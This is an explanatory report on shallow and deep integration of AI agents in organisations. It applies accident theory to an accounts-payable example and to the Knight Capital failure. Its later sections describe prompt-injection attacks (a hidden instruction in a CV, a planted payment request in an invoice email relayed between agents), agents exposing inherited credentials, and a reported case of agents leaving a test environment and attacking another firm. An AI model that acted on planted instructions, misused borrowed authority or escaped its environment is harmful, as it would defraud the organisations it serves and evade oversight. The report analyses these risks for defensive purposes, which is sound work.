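# Shallow and Deep Integration of AI Agents in Organisations, and How Risk Grows with Depth

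## What shallow and deep integration mean

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that software runs in a loop so that it can work through a task in several steps and act on other programs. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and process documents. Integration depth is how far an organisation has built an agent into its work. In a shallow integration, the agent is a separate tool, and a member of staff reads its output and transfers it by hand. In a deep integration, the agent has accounts in the organisation's live systems and acts there directly, and staff and other programs come to depend on what it does. Depth matters because a mistake that a member of staff would have discarded in a shallow integration can become a payment or an order in a deep one.

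### How an agent acts

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count a system as an agent only if it works in a loop of three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model does the planning, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into an action and feeds the result back as new input.

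A tool is a function that the harness can run, such as querying a database, sending an email or making a bank transfer. For most tools the agent also needs an account and a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its identity to the other system. That system then applies the account's permissions, and a payment request from a model looks much like one from a person. Microsoft, for example, sells a Payables Agent for supplier invoices, which acts as a user of the customer's accounting software with a role and permissions that the customer assigns.

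Security engineers have an old rule for such accounts, called least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the access its task needs. The rule is simple but tedious to follow, because narrow permissions cause interruptions that broad ones would avoid.

### Five dimensions of depth

In shallow integration, the agent has little access of its own, and a person transfers its output to the organisation's systems. In deep integration, the agent has standing access to live systems and acts inside them, and other work relies on what it does. Depth varies between these extremes along five dimensions: authority, data, place in the workflow, links to other agents, and dependence.

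Authority is what the agent's account allows it to change. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. It also distinguishes changes that staff can easily reverse, such as booking a meeting in the wrong slot, from those they cannot, such as sending an email to an outside party.

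Read access carries risks of its own. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding assistant that runs on company-wide credentials, so an employee who isn't allowed to see a piece of source code can ask the assistant to fetch it. Engineers call a program whose access can be misused this way a confused deputy. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes another risk, in which an agent combines data from several systems into a collection that nobody anticipated when granting access to each system.

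An agent's place in the workflow concerns which steps come between its output and the effect of that output. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a shift from processing information to supporting decisions and then to executing tasks. Organisations often slow execution with an approval gate, where an action waits for a person's consent.

Links are the channels through which one agent affects another. Reid and colleagues count messages, direct calls between programs, and files that two agents both read and write. According to a case study that IMDA published, the drug company MSD limits these links. By default, agents that come with a vendor's software may act only inside that software.

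Dependence is how much other work relies on the agent, and it is the hardest of the five to observe. An administrator can look up an agent's permissions, but has no similar list of the people who have stopped checking its figures. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions, so it becomes more deeply integrated although nobody has granted it anything new. This increases its organisational entanglement, which is the degree to which people, records and other systems depend on it. Nobody can then change or withdraw the agent alone.

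An agent can be shallow on one dimension and deep on another. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at ExxonMobil that helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. The agent only advises and cannot act on any physical or production system, and engineers make every consequential decision. Some of those decisions concern the size of equipment that nobody can take back once it is installed in a well. The agent is fairly shallow if engineers work through each recommendation, but if they routinely accept its proposals, it determines what equipment is installed even though it has no write access.

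Zheng and colleagues defend the advisory setting by arguing that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, though they grant that advice can indirectly degrade human decisions. How often reviewers catch such flaws is an empirical question, and *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) gives a partial reason for doubt. It presents 8,356 imagined risk scenarios covering 2,078 real job tasks. The two largest categories, erroneous actions by agents and the erosion of workers' skills, mostly involved agents that assisted a worker rather than replaced one. Because the scenarios are imagined, they show ways a person in the loop can fail, but not how often this happens.

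The opposite mismatch also exists. *Who Governs the Machine?* lists agent accounts that stay active after their project has ended. Such an account may keep wide authority and data access even though no one depends on it. A single depth score would hide these mismatches, so a profile across the five dimensions is more useful.

### An accounts-payable assistant at four depths

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time. In its July guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly asks for visibility into the agent's activity and ways to interrupt or halt it and reverse its actions. The depth of integration affects each of these abilities, as an ordinary office task shows.

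Accounts payable is the part of a finance department that records and pays suppliers' invoices. Suppose a company buys paper from one supplier and paint from another with a nearly identical name, and its assistant mistakes a paper invoice for a paint invoice.

At the shallowest level of integration, the assistant drafts text for a clerk and has no access to any company system. The clerk pastes in an invoice and gets back a suggested ledger entry. If the entry is wrong, the clerk can see the error by comparing it with the invoice and delete the draft, with nothing to undo because the entry was never recorded.

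Next, the company lets the assistant read the ledger, the supplier list and the invoice mailbox, and it proposes a supplier and an account code. The clerk sees a completed form with a plausible supplier name and has to open the original invoice to notice anything wrong. The clerk can still stop the error, and so can the manager who releases the weekly payments. Until that release, a bookkeeper can undo the entry. Microsoft's Payables Agent is integrated slightly more deeply. Microsoft says it monitors a mailbox for invoices, matches vendors, and creates draft purchase documents that staff then approve. Even this early, the workflow starts to change to suit the agent. Microsoft tells customers to give it full ownership of the mailbox and to make sure that users cannot accidentally read or remove the emails.

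At the third depth, the assistant pays any invoice up to $5,000 without asking. Nobody sees the error before the money leaves. The monthly bank reconciliation may not reveal it either, because the ledger and the bank statement both record a payment to the paint company. The first person to notice may well be the unpaid paper supplier. An administrator can suspend the assistant's account, but only after someone has reported the error. The company can't reverse the payment unless its bank or the paint company cooperates. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. The $5,000 limit caps the size of each payment, but without a second limit on the daily total, it doesn't stop the assistant from repeating the error.

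Finally, the company adds a purchasing agent, which chooses suppliers partly by payment history, and a treasury agent, which forecasts cash from the payables records and moves money between accounts. The purchasing agent finds no recent business with a paper supplier and may order elsewhere. Each of the three teams can check its own records and find nothing odd, because all the records come from the same wrong entry. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar chain of agents that approve payments, in which fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused an error. Finance can stop its own assistant, but the other two agents keep acting on what it has already written. To undo the error, people from three departments must find every order and transfer that relied on it.

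The error is the same at all four depths, but its reach grows with depth. Reach means the systems, records and people that one action can affect, and engineers call this the blast radius.

Few companies had adopted the last arrangement by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that organisations rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose. Agents mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code.

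A company can also run one agent at several depths. Dayos, an automation firm in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is practical. Its agent resolves about 60% of them without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

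### Depth, capability and autonomy

Depth is easy to confuse with capability and autonomy, partly because vendors tend to advertise all three together. Capability is how well an agent can do a task, and autonomy is how long it acts without asking.

ExxonMobil has a second agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of doing the whole job unsupervised, but the company has staff approve its consequential actions because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data further down the line. On their account, capability sets an upper limit, and the organisation decides how much of it to use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same point about autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They keep the model, the tools and the user's request the same and vary only the user's role, from operating the agent to merely observing it. Anthropic found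 some evidence of this in practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the whole cause.

An agent's autonomy can also differ from its depth of integration. An agent that searches the public web for an hour and hands over a memo is autonomous but shallowly integrated. The accounts-payable assistant could ask permission for every payment and still be deeply integrated if treasury relies on its records to plan cash.

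Depth of integration, capability and autonomy probably rise together in most companies, since managers give more access to agents that perform well and then check them less. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, say that an agent can have more autonomy only if outside direction and oversight are less frequent or weaker. Most evaluations of autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which makes the two harder to separate. If a study found more losses among deeply integrated agents, the cause might therefore be different models or longer unattended runs rather than the depth of integration.

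### An accounting of expected loss

A simple product helps to keep the possible effects of depth apart:

Expected loss = chance of a fault × reach × chance that nobody stops it in time × share of the damage that nobody can recover

Here reach has to be expressed as a value, such as the money at stake. The example below uses invented figures to calculate the product for the accounts-payable assistant handling a typical invoice of $4,000.

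| Depth | Chance of a fault per invoice | Reach | Not stopped in time | Not recoverable | Expected loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text | 3% | $4,000 | 5% | 25% | $1.50 |
| Reads the ledger | 2% | $4,000 | 10% | 25% | $2.00 |
| Pays within a limit | 1% | $12,000 | 80% | 25% | $24.00 |
| Linked to purchasing and treasury | 1% | $30,000 | 90% | 40% | $108.00 |

The figures assume that the assistant makes fewer mistakes as it gains access, and that once it can pay by itself, a wrong match also misdirects the next two invoices. The loss still rises twelvefold from when the assistant only reads invoices to when it pays them. The fault rate would have to fall from one invoice in 100 to one in 1,200 to bring the loss back to $2.00. Different figures would change these results, and a company whose staff rarely caught mistakes would lose much less by removing their checks.

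Deeper integration can raise or lower the chance of a fault. An assistant that reads the ledger can spot a duplicate invoice that a drafting tool would miss. But if it also reads a mailbox open to outsiders, it is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. Reach grows with authority and links almost by definition, so evidence that deep agents can affect more systems proves little. The main uncertainty is the chance that nobody stops a fault, which depends on whether approval gates work, whether staff still check, and how tightly coupled the systems are. Accident theorists call systems tightly coupled when one part's failure passes to the next with little time to intervene. The recoverable share of the damage depends mostly on the kind of action, though links can lower it by spreading the damage across systems.

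Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors vary independently, and deeper integration may make them correlated. Suppose that half of all faults reach $2,000 and staff miss 10% of them, while the other half reach $50,000 and staff miss 90%. Multiplying the averages, $26,000 and 50%, gives an unstopped loss of $13,000 per fault, but the true figure is $22,600. A fault that spreads across three departments may well be both larger and harder for any one of them to see. The product also omits the cost of switching the agent off, which for a deeply integrated agent may exceed the cost of the fault.

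A good test of whether depth itself raises risk would keep the model, the task and the agent's autonomy fixed and change one dimension of depth, for instance by giving the agent write access in half of a company's offices, chosen at random. It would count actions as well as failures, because a deep agent that handles a hundred times as many invoices can produce more failures even if it is safer per invoice. It would also record money lost and work undone, and compare them with the losses when clerks do the same job by hand. If wider access left the share of faults that go unstopped unchanged, and reduced the fault rate by a larger factor than it increased reach, depth would have lowered the risk.

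## What accident theory predicts for tightly coupled organisations

Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether some organisations are bound to have accidents because of how their parts connect. This debate concerns the most uncertain factor in expected loss, the chance that nobody stops a fault in time. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems extra warnings and safeguards cannot reduce that chance to zero.

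### Perrow's two axes

Perrow's theory began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of a reactor's core melted. Perrow's later summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

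Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes, so engineers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer foresaw and defeat those safeguards. How likely this is depends on where a system falls on the first of Perrow's two axes, which runs from linear to complex interactions. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. A chemical plant is complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, while an assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect near the end.

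The second axis is coupling. In a loosely coupled system, work can wait, steps can change order, and staff can find substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find another lecturer or retract a bad decision. In a tightly coupled system, delay is impossible and there is only one way to do the job. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people can understand its failure even if they can't contain it.

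Complexity and tight coupling are worst in combination, because operators can't understand what is going wrong and don't have time to find out. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because it is an inescapable property of the system, however rare. Most accidents are instead component failures, which people could have prevented. Perrow attributes even the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes.

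The combination also makes it hard to decide who should have authority. When interactions are complex, the people close to the work need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. But tight coupling requires central control, because the response must be immediate and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once, and saw no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

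### The accounts-payable assistant on the two axes

Deeper integration adds complexity through shared data and links between agents. It tightens coupling when agents can act without approval, because this removes a point at which work could wait. Dependence also tightens coupling, since a company whose clerks no longer process invoices has no substitute if the assistant fails.

| Depth | Interactions | Coupling | Accident to expect |
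|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text | Linear | Loose | A wrong draft, which the clerk can delete |
| Reads the ledger | Mostly linear | Loose | A plausible wrong entry, with days to correct it |
| Pays within a limit | Mostly linear | Tight | A wrong payment that is easy to explain but hard to reverse |
| Linked to purchasing and treasury | Complex | Tight | Occasionally, several small faults that combine before anyone understands them |

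The misread paper invoice is a component failure even at the deepest level of integration, because one mistake spreads along a route that an engineer could have mapped beforehand. A system accident involves interactions that would have been hard to foresee. Suppose the unpaid paper supplier sends its invoice again. The assistant's duplicate check finds that invoice number marked as paid in the ledger and rejects the invoice. The purchasing agent counts the rejection against the supplier and orders elsewhere. The treasury agent, expecting fewer bills for paper, locks up the spare cash for three months. Every agent has followed its rules, but the duplicate check, a sensible safeguard, has prevented the original mistake from being corrected.

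The theory also suggests who should be in charge. Clerks can manage the first two arrangements on their own. Once the assistant pays by itself, the company needs central rules that work without anyone's judgement, such as a daily limit and an automatic stop. The linked arrangement needs both clerks and central control, because the clerk who answers the supplier's angry phone call is best placed to notice that something is odd, but only someone with authority over all three departments can halt all three agents. If some of the agents belong to other companies, nobody may have that authority. Reid and colleagues find that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents.

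Perrow's theory predicts that deeper integration increases danger only where it removes slack. If every payment, order and transfer waited for a weekly run, the three agents would still be linked and deeply integrated, but staff would have days to sort out a problem.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied American air traffic control and aircraft carriers to learn why some hazardous organisations have very good safety records. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises and criticises their work. The researchers credited the safety records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a readiness to let people with direct knowledge decide. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking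 sailor can abort a landing. *Organizing for Reliability* describes organisations with different authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency work. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation can move authority as conditions change.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools in 1993 on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. According to Perrow, high-reliability theory did worse, because training was often ineffective, units failed to learn from accidents, and safety came second to production pressure and group interests. However, Perrow was a party to the dispute, and Leveson and colleagues think the same record supports either side. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which could be due to a robust system or a long run of luck.

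It is doubtful that much of this would carry over to a finance department. As Leveson and colleagues point out, the researchers chose organisations for their good records, so the studies cannot show that the practices they observed caused those records. These organisations also understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. A finance department that uses AI agents works with models that nobody fully understands and that vendors keep replacing, and it has to keep getting invoices paid.

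Engineers have tried to apply the principles anyway. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes them as a guide for building agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches five of them to features of a system that has several agents do the same step and acts on their consensus. One principle is deference to expertise, which on an aircraft carrier means listening to the person who knows the equipment. A vote among models is a weak equivalent, because copies of one model may all lack the same knowledge.

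### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, accepts that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but she and her colleagues object to how Perrow uses the terms. Perrow never defines coupling exactly, and places whole industries on a chart as if every plant in an industry had the same design. The chart also fits the accident record poorly. It ranks commercial aircraft among the most dangerous systems, though they have very few accidents, and ranks mining lower, though it has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that the placements might be circular, with industries judged loosely coupled because they had few accidents.

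Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted the handoffs between controllers, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow also says that separation rules loosened the coupling. Coupling is therefore largely a design choice, and a company can make a similar choice when it decides how long to wait before sending a payment.

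Leveson's second objection is that a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe, because accidents can happen when no part has failed. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, as engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the lander was still above the surface.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst lists the constraints that must hold, asks who or what enforces each one, and checks whether the enforcer gets accurate feedback. In accounts payable, one constraint is that money goes only to the firm that sent the goods. When the assistant drafts text, the clerk enforces this by looking at the invoice. When the assistant pays by itself, it relies on its own supplier match, and the main feedback is a complaint weeks later. Deep integration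 is dangerous on this account because the company removed a controller without replacing it, which does not imply that accidents are inevitable. Unlike Perrow's chart, this analysis also suggests a remedy.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a language-model tool for safety analysis. It treats the model, the software checks around it and the engineer on call as controllers, and examines how each one's actions could be unsafe. The hazards it found include two that a test of the model's answers alone would miss: a report emailed while validation errors remain unresolved, and a call to the model that nobody logs.

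### How safeguards add complexity

The two schools disagree most sharply about backups. High-reliability researchers regard them as a source of safety. Perrow and Sagan warn that each backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and that people take more risks when they trust it. The Challenger space shuttle had a second rubber seal behind the first in each joint. Leveson and colleagues report that confidence in the second seal helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. The first seal failed, which led the second to fail too. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

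Modern aircraft provide closer parallels to software agents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic protections sometimes failed and delayed the crew's diagnosis, false alerts prompted wrong actions, and hidden links between systems made backups fail together. Because all eighteen cases involved trouble, they can show how protective automation makes things worse but not how often it prevents an accident. Crews resolved many of the problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation, which requires them to know what each part is doing.

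*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal for companies to make agents the first responders to faults in their own software, calling an engineer only when the agents are stuck. Hochstein regards this as a form of control automation, and notes that the agent, as the new controller, is itself among the most complex software that people have built.

Not every safeguard has this drawback. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, loosen the coupling or add an interlock, which is a device that blocks an action until a condition holds. The accounts-payable company could have a second model review the first one's supplier match, but if both read the same ambiguous name, they may well make the same mistake, which is a common-mode failure. A rule that the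 bank account on the invoice must match the supplier's record would catch the paper and paint mix-up without another agent.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares, lost over $460 million through software that contained no language model. Its order router filled each customer order by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges, and nobody approved these individually. The router was deeply integrated in this report's sense because it had standing access to live markets, its trades were hard to reverse, and it came after most of the firm's other checks.

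*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped that code once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, for a new New York Stock Exchange programme, Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Installation began on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

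From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

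Within minutes of the opening, senior staff saw the positions grow in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the router was still trading, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

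Perrow's theory describes the course of the accident well. Several faults, each harmless for years or days, combined in a way that baffled the staff, and tight coupling left them no time to respond. The theory fits the causes less well, because in a true system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. Leveson's approach explains the causes better. One part of the order system recorded that customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings on its conduct.

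The case shows that a routine software error can become ruinous when a program has wide authority and nobody can stop it quickly. A single case can't establish how often that happens, or whether a language model in the router's place would have made it more or less likely. An agent might have noticed that it was buying the same shares repeatedly, or it might have made a mistake that was harder to spot.

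### Applications to AI agents

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's framework to AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, and other writers extended it to agents in 2025 and 2026, mostly by analogy. DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026) argues that security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' networks for attacks, are already complex and tightly coupled, and that adding agents whose behaviour varies from run to run will produce many normal accidents. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks between agents in companies, says that organisation theory, including Perrow's, anticipated several of its categories.

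*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies to AI a pattern that David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for earlier automation. Staff invent workarounds for the new technology's quirks, which hide the system's complexity and make it seem to run smoothly from a distance. When a situation arises that the workarounds cannot handle, managers blame human error. Allspaw's software engineering examples are plausible but hypothetical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also relies on scenarios, including one in which trading agents on an electricity grid follow one another and destabilise prices.

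Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, dispute the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. In the accidents they review, people in the organisations usually already knew of the hazard but failed to act because of incentives, haste or poor communication. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes the related argument that AI developers may come to treat a breach of safety norms as normal after it has repeatedly caused no disaster. If these accounts are right, a company could learn more by asking its staff what worries them than by charting its agents on two axes.

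*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that applying Perrow's accident theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the label "normal accident" to an incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked another company, but it does not identify which small failures combined or where time ran out. Its more useful argument is that a society may reasonably decide that some accidents are less burdensome than rebuilding the technology, and can learn from them.

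### How far the analogy holds

Much of Perrow's pessimism concerned systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. A wrong invoice can't do that, so a company might sensibly accept an occasional accident in accounts payable, though it would be intolerable in a reactor. Physics also makes a reactor tightly coupled, because the core keeps producing heat after operators shut it down. A payment can usually wait until tomorrow, so tight coupling in an office mostly results from a decision to save time or money.

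Software can also be tested in ways that a reactor cannot. The company could copy its ledger, run last year's invoices through all three agents, and introduce faults on purpose. These tests are more useful when wrong outputs are easy to spot. Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in software engineering, where programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge it. Accounts payable falls between the two, because it is easy to check the arithmetic but not whether the supplier is right. A single successful run also proves less for a language model than for deterministic software, because the model may handle the same invoice differently next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically.

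Rolling software back restores the program but doesn't recover money it has already sent, and Knight's engineers made their loss worse by restoring old code. A company that uses one model in ten departments may repeat that model's mistakes in all of them, and the faster the agents act, the less time anyone has to notice. The analogy with hazardous industries is therefore fairly good for agents that take fast, irreversible actions and draw on shared data, but poor for agents whose work waits in a queue.

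### Predictions that could fail

Perrow's basic claim is almost impossible to refute, because it sets no deadline. If a company runs linked agents for five years without a system accident, a defender can say it has been lucky. A fair test has to measure coupling and complexity before any failure occurs. For coupling, the company could compare how long an action takes to become irreversible with how long staff take to notice and stop a fault. For complexity, it could count shared data sources and loops in which an agent's output returns to it as input.

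Perrow's distinctive prediction is that linking agents and removing delays together do more harm than the two effects added up. A company could test this with the same kind of randomised office trial that would test depth itself, but with four groups, so that linked and separate agents are each tried with and without a one-day delay on every action. Suppose separate agents with a delay lose $100 per thousand invoices, removing the delay adds $200 to the loss, and linking the agents adds $100. If the effects add up, linked agents with no delay should lose $400. Perrow's theory predicts a good deal more, and a result near $400 would count against it. Since system accidents are rare, the trial would need very many invoices, or would have to count near misses as well.

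A different test would distinguish Perrow's theory from Leveson's. Analysts would use Leveson's method to list every hazard they could find. They would do this before launch, because almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards. If nearly all later losses came from listed hazards, Perrow's claim that such accidents are unforeseeable would fail for this type of system. If many came from combinations that nobody had listed, better controls on known hazards would not be enough, and the company would have reason to unlink the agents or slow them down. High-reliability theory can be tested by comparing offices with identical software. It predicts fewer losses where staff are better at reporting small faults and have the authority to stop the agent.

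## How access, shared data and linked agents spread a fault

A fault in an AI agent can start as the agent's own mistake or as an instruction planted by an outsider. Five features of deep integration help the fault spread: the agent's authority, the data it reads, the handoffs in its workflow, its links to other agents, and how fast it acts. Most published analysis of these mechanisms is expert reasoning with invented examples, backed by a small number of experiments.

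The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on linked agents with support from the Australian government. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents under one organisation's control can fail together even if each is safe alone. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues extended the analysis to agents that deal with other organisations, and listed the conditions that make each failure more likely.

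### Borrowed authority

An agent often acts with its own credentials, or with credentials inherited from the computer it runs on, rather than those of the person making the request. This can make it a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a firm that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the firm's billing records. A customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the file for the notes, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both its user and its owner, and no way to keep the two apart.

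In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent write access to the files on its computers so that it can install updates. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. A drafting tool with no access could only have written instructions for the employee.

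*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* reports a small test of inherited credentials. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran commands on a machine whose settings contained secret keys, and it exposed the keys in all ten runs. After the researcher removed the keys from the settings, the agent exposed nothing in another ten runs and still finished every task. This resembles a fair test of integration depth, because the model and the task stayed the same and only the access changed. However, the test covered a single invented scenario and counted exposed keys rather than losses.

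Companies can also check each action against a rule before it takes effect. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, inspected the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and one from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none checks the details of each action, such as whether a refund may go to a particular account. Developers can add that check, so the audit doesn't show how many companies run agents without it.

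Authority is harder to track when one agent delegates to another. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a second agent. The second agent needs the text but doesn't need to send it anywhere. *DelegateGuard* proposes that an agent may pass on all or some of its own permissions, but no others.

### Untrusted text and private data

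An accounts assistant that reads incoming mail is exposed to prompt injection, because anyone can plant instructions in a message to the company. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

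Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers learned to fix it by marking a customer's entry as data that the database must never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training the model to give priority to its user, or by labelling outside text as data. But David C argues, from how models work rather than from measurements, that there may never be a complete fix. The GPT-5.1 test gives this slight support, because the agent still followed planted instructions in five of ten runs after the researcher added a filter, down from nine of ten without it.

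The amount of harm depends on the agent's access. In the CV example, the likely harm is a wasted interview. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a more serious case. An employee asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment system can confirm which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that the request began in a stranger's email.

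David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two programmers. Suppliers can't make payments from the company's account, so an assistant that has just read a supplier's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, this rule forbids the accounts-payable assistant that reads the mailbox and pays small invoices by itself. The company would have to split the job. One agent could copy the supplier, amount and order number into a form, and ordinary software could compare the form with the purchase order before paying.

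In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers and found a general trade-off between flexibility and security. An agent that reads arbitrary outside text, handles sensitive records and chooses its own steps can do more, but it gives attackers more ways in. The survey compares designs and does not count attacks, though attackers have used prompt injection in real intrusions.

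Private data can also leak without an attacker. Suppose a manager uses the office assistant to plan redundancies, and an employee later asks the same assistant why the training budget has shrunk. If both conversations share a context, the text the model works from at a given moment, the answer may mention the redundancies. According to Reid and colleagues, this happens because developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so the models do not reliably track who may know what.

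The experiments they cite support this, with some reservations. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found that models leaked private information about 40% of the time when summarising meetings, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation gets longer, which suggests that short tests understate the problem.

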